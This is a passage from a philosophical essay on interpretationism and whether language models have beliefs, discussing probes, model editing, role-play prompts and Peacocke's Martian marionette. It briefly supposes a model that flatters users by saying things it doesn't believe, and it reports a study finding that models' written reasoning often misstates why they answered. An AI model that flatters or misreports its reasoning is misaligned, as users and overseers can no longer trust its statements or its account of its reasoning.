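An interpreter who takes the exact text as evidence may not notice any problem, because the two users typed different things. As with the creature in the round room, giving every situation its own fact makes the theory fit anything. He should therefore leave differences of wording off his list unless he has reason to think they matter. Then he will find that the chatbot had the same evidence twice and gave incompatible answers. Even identical prompts can produce incompatible answers, because chatbots choose partly at random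 among probable continuations.

One remedy is to count a chatbot as accepting a sentence only if it would assert it on repeated trials and in any reasonable wording. The chatbot in the example would then have no opinion about Harvard. Chalmers similarly takes consistently correct answers to suggest true beliefs, and the same wrong answer every time to suggest a false one. When the answers vary, he suggests that the model may be in a state the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls *in-between believing*, neither definitely believing a thing nor definitely failing to. Marti's models don't include such a state. The interpreter also still has to decide which wordings are reasonable, and if he allows enough leading questions, the test will probably rule out most of a chatbot's beliefs.

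In one of two other replies, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. One agent might play chess and have no interest in poetry, while another writes poems. Marti's interpreter could accommodate this by giving the agents different plausibility orders but the same language, as he would for two women who both speak English. But many conversations are short, so he would often have to work out an agent's order from only a few answers.

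Alternatively, a model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursue it by saying things it doesn't believe. Its answers would then be no better evidence of what it accepts than the umbrella seller's calls. To discount a chatbot's flattery, the interpreter would need to know its goal, which he would have to learn either from the same unreliable answers or from other evidence.

Assigned roles raise the same difficulty. If a user asks a chatbot to play a medieval sailor who thinks the earth is flat, an interpreter who has read the instruction won't take "The earth is flat" as sincere. But the interpreter can't just remove the role to hear the chatbot speak as itself, because its usual manner of answering also comes from training and often from instructions that a company has added to the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein note that these influences act together with the user's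 instructions, and that no clear hierarchy of goals unites them.

### Looking inside

An interpreter of a language model can use facts about its internal workings as well as its answers. Chalmers proposes *computational interpretation*, which uses the computational facts about a system and relevant facts about its environment to work out its beliefs, desires and similar attitudes. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, connection strengths, current activity, inputs and outputs, and history. Researchers can know nearly all such facts about a computer program, whereas Lewis's interpreter needed impossible knowledge of every particle in Karl's body.

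Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. For a program playing chess, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. The log has to record whole propositions and the system's attitudes towards them. Someone who knew only that the concepts "kill" and "humans" were active couldn't tell whether the system was representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

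In the Othello experiment, Li and colleagues trained *probes*, small separate programs that predicted from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares held a black piece, a white piece or no piece. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. A probe might pick up a correlation that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the activity, for example so that it represented a white piece where there was a black one. The model's moves then suited the altered board, so they depended on an internal representation of the position, at least in this small artificial world.

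To train a probe, researchers must know which propositions are true, which is easy for a board game but hard for most of what people talk about. Probes also have no obvious way to detect goals.

Another experiment that Chalmers describes had more mixed results. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) located a middle layer of a language model that was important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and altered it so that the model answered "Rome". The model also began to give related answers, such as telling people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But later tests found that it still didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". By the acceptance principle, a subject accepts either both or neither of two sentences that express the same proposition. So the alteration seems to have fallen short of changing a belief, or the model failed to connect two ways of saying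 the same thing, as people sometimes do.

A model's own account of its reasoning is not a reliable log either. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Chalmers cites a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who found that these steps often misstate why a model gave its answer.

Researchers disagree about whether language models internally distinguish truth from falsehood. Goldstein and Levinstein mention two studies that claim to have found such a distinction and a critique that considers both flawed. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) propose conditions that an internal state should meet to be treated as a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Herrmann and Levinstein consider the evidence for such states in models inconclusive.

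Looking inside a model may not settle what the log should contain. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy and psychology conference, argues that several incompatible sets of attitudes may satisfy every constraint on interpreting an agent. If so, there would be no unique log to recover, and what researchers wrote down would depend on their earlier choices. With the prompt about Lu, they might record the same computation as the judgement that Lu is a professor or as the judgement that the user says Lu is one. The abstract concludes that we must either give up this approach to interpretation or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one answer.

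Chalmers would look for such constraints in theories of what gives mental states their content. Some of these theories appeal to the information a state carries, and others to how the system uses the state. He thinks neither kind is likely to be sufficient by itself, and that theories based on use often leave much undetermined. In Lu's case, a researcher might check whether the same state occurs when a user reports something the model has strong reason to doubt. If so, the state probably represents what the user said.

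### Is being interpretable enough?

Suppose an interpreter overcomes these difficulties and finds beliefs that fit a dog or a chatbot very well. Whether the dog or chatbot has those beliefs depends on which version of interpretationism is correct. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, following William Child, distinguish two versions. On *pure* interpretationism, anything that an interpreter can suitably interpret as having certain beliefs has them. On *supplemented* interpretationism, it has them only if further background conditions also hold.

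The pure version may be too generous, since someone could interpret a thermometer as believing that it is 20 degrees. Daniel Dennett, another leading interpretationist, would reply that we should attribute beliefs to something only if doing so explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. Lederman and Mahowald make the comparison more precise with three tests: an explanation should be accurate, make predictions in a wide range of circumstances, and allow people to derive those predictions easily. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground fails the second test, since we have no independent way to know when it will want to. By contrast, saying that a friend buys coffee because she wants some lets us predict that she won't want more after four cups.

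Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists can make a case that language models have beliefs, because attributing beliefs to a model can help predict what it will say. For example, if a model says without any evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, attributing that belief to it helps predict that it will also say her office is in Cambridge. The attribution wouldn't help if the model contradicted itself about everything. They add that having beliefs in this sense needn't be impressive, since on many views rabbits, spiders and fish have them too.

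Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that every viable interpretationist theory predicts that language agents like those in Smallville have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about such agents, because users set the agents' goals, many agents start each session without memories of earlier ones, and their apparent values may be a patchwork of dispositions from different stages of training.

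Other philosophers reach similar conclusions without making interpretation central. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, argues that whether someone believes something depends on their actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience, not on the deeper architecture of their mind. On his view, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe it, something with the right behaviour and patterns of reasoning but no experience would be a borderline believer. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that people's ordinary habit of attributing beliefs and desires to language models gives us some reason to do so, though other evidence could override it. The paper recommends more caution about attributing consciousness to them. Chalmers avoids the dispute by defining broader attitudes that don't require a mind, so even a thermostat can represent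 the temperature and have a goal.

Christopher Peacocke invented a case that tests whether the right behaviour is enough for having beliefs. As Byrne describes it in *Interpretivism*, a computer on Mars remotely controls a human body that has no brain. The computer contains a vast but finite list of conditionals, which specify what a typical human being would do given any past history and any present stimulation. The Body, as Peacocke calls it, therefore behaves exactly like a person. Peacocke concludes that it has no beliefs and is "just a Martian marionette".

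If this is right, pure interpretationism is false. The Body would pass Lederman and Mahowald's tests for having beliefs, because nobody could predict its behaviour by searching such an enormous list. Marti's account doesn't settle whether the Body has beliefs. His interpreter could stand next to the Body at a wet window and record that it sees the drops, but if Peacocke is right, the Body has no perceptual beliefs to record.

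Byrne finds Peacocke's verdict debatable, but doesn't think it would refute the view that an ideal interpreter can discover all our beliefs. On a supplemented form of interpretationism, the interpreter can learn how the Body works and take this into account. There would be a serious problem only if it mattered that the Martians controlling the Body could think. The interpreter would then have to find out whether they could, and they might be puppets of Venusians, who might be puppets of Plutonians. Byrne believes the Martians are a distraction. If someone shrank the computer and put it inside the Body's skull, our considered opinion of the Body's mental life should stay the same.

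The relevant difference might instead be that the computer only looks up answers. Language models don't seem to work entirely by lookup. Li and colleagues trained a version of their Othello model on games that began with only three of the four opening moves, and it played just as well in games that began with the fourth. Someone who agrees with Peacocke about the Body could therefore still attribute beliefs to a model that generalises in this way.

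Byrne's own objection to the idea of an ideal interpreter is that people have beliefs that never show in their behavior. You might notice a rabbit in the grass during a walk, give no sign of it and soon forget it. An interpreter who knew only what you actually did would miss this belief. She could also be wrong about beliefs that seem obvious. A man who reaches for a cup and says it is there may think it is an illusion and be hiding this from whoever is tricking him. To rule this out, she would need to know what he would have done in other circumstances, and no ordinary observer knows enough about that.

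This objection is weaker for language models. Researchers can copy a model and rerun it from the same point with one sentence of the prompt changed, so they can observe many of the responses that Byrne's interpreter could only guess at. But they can't try every prompt, and they still have to interpret the answers.

Byrne also considers the much weaker claim that something has a mind if an ideal interpreter would judge that it has one, even if she can't tell exactly what it believes. He thinks this would be very hard to refute with a counterexample. But he suspects it appeals to us mainly because other people so clearly have minds, and we can't take it for granted that a language model has one.
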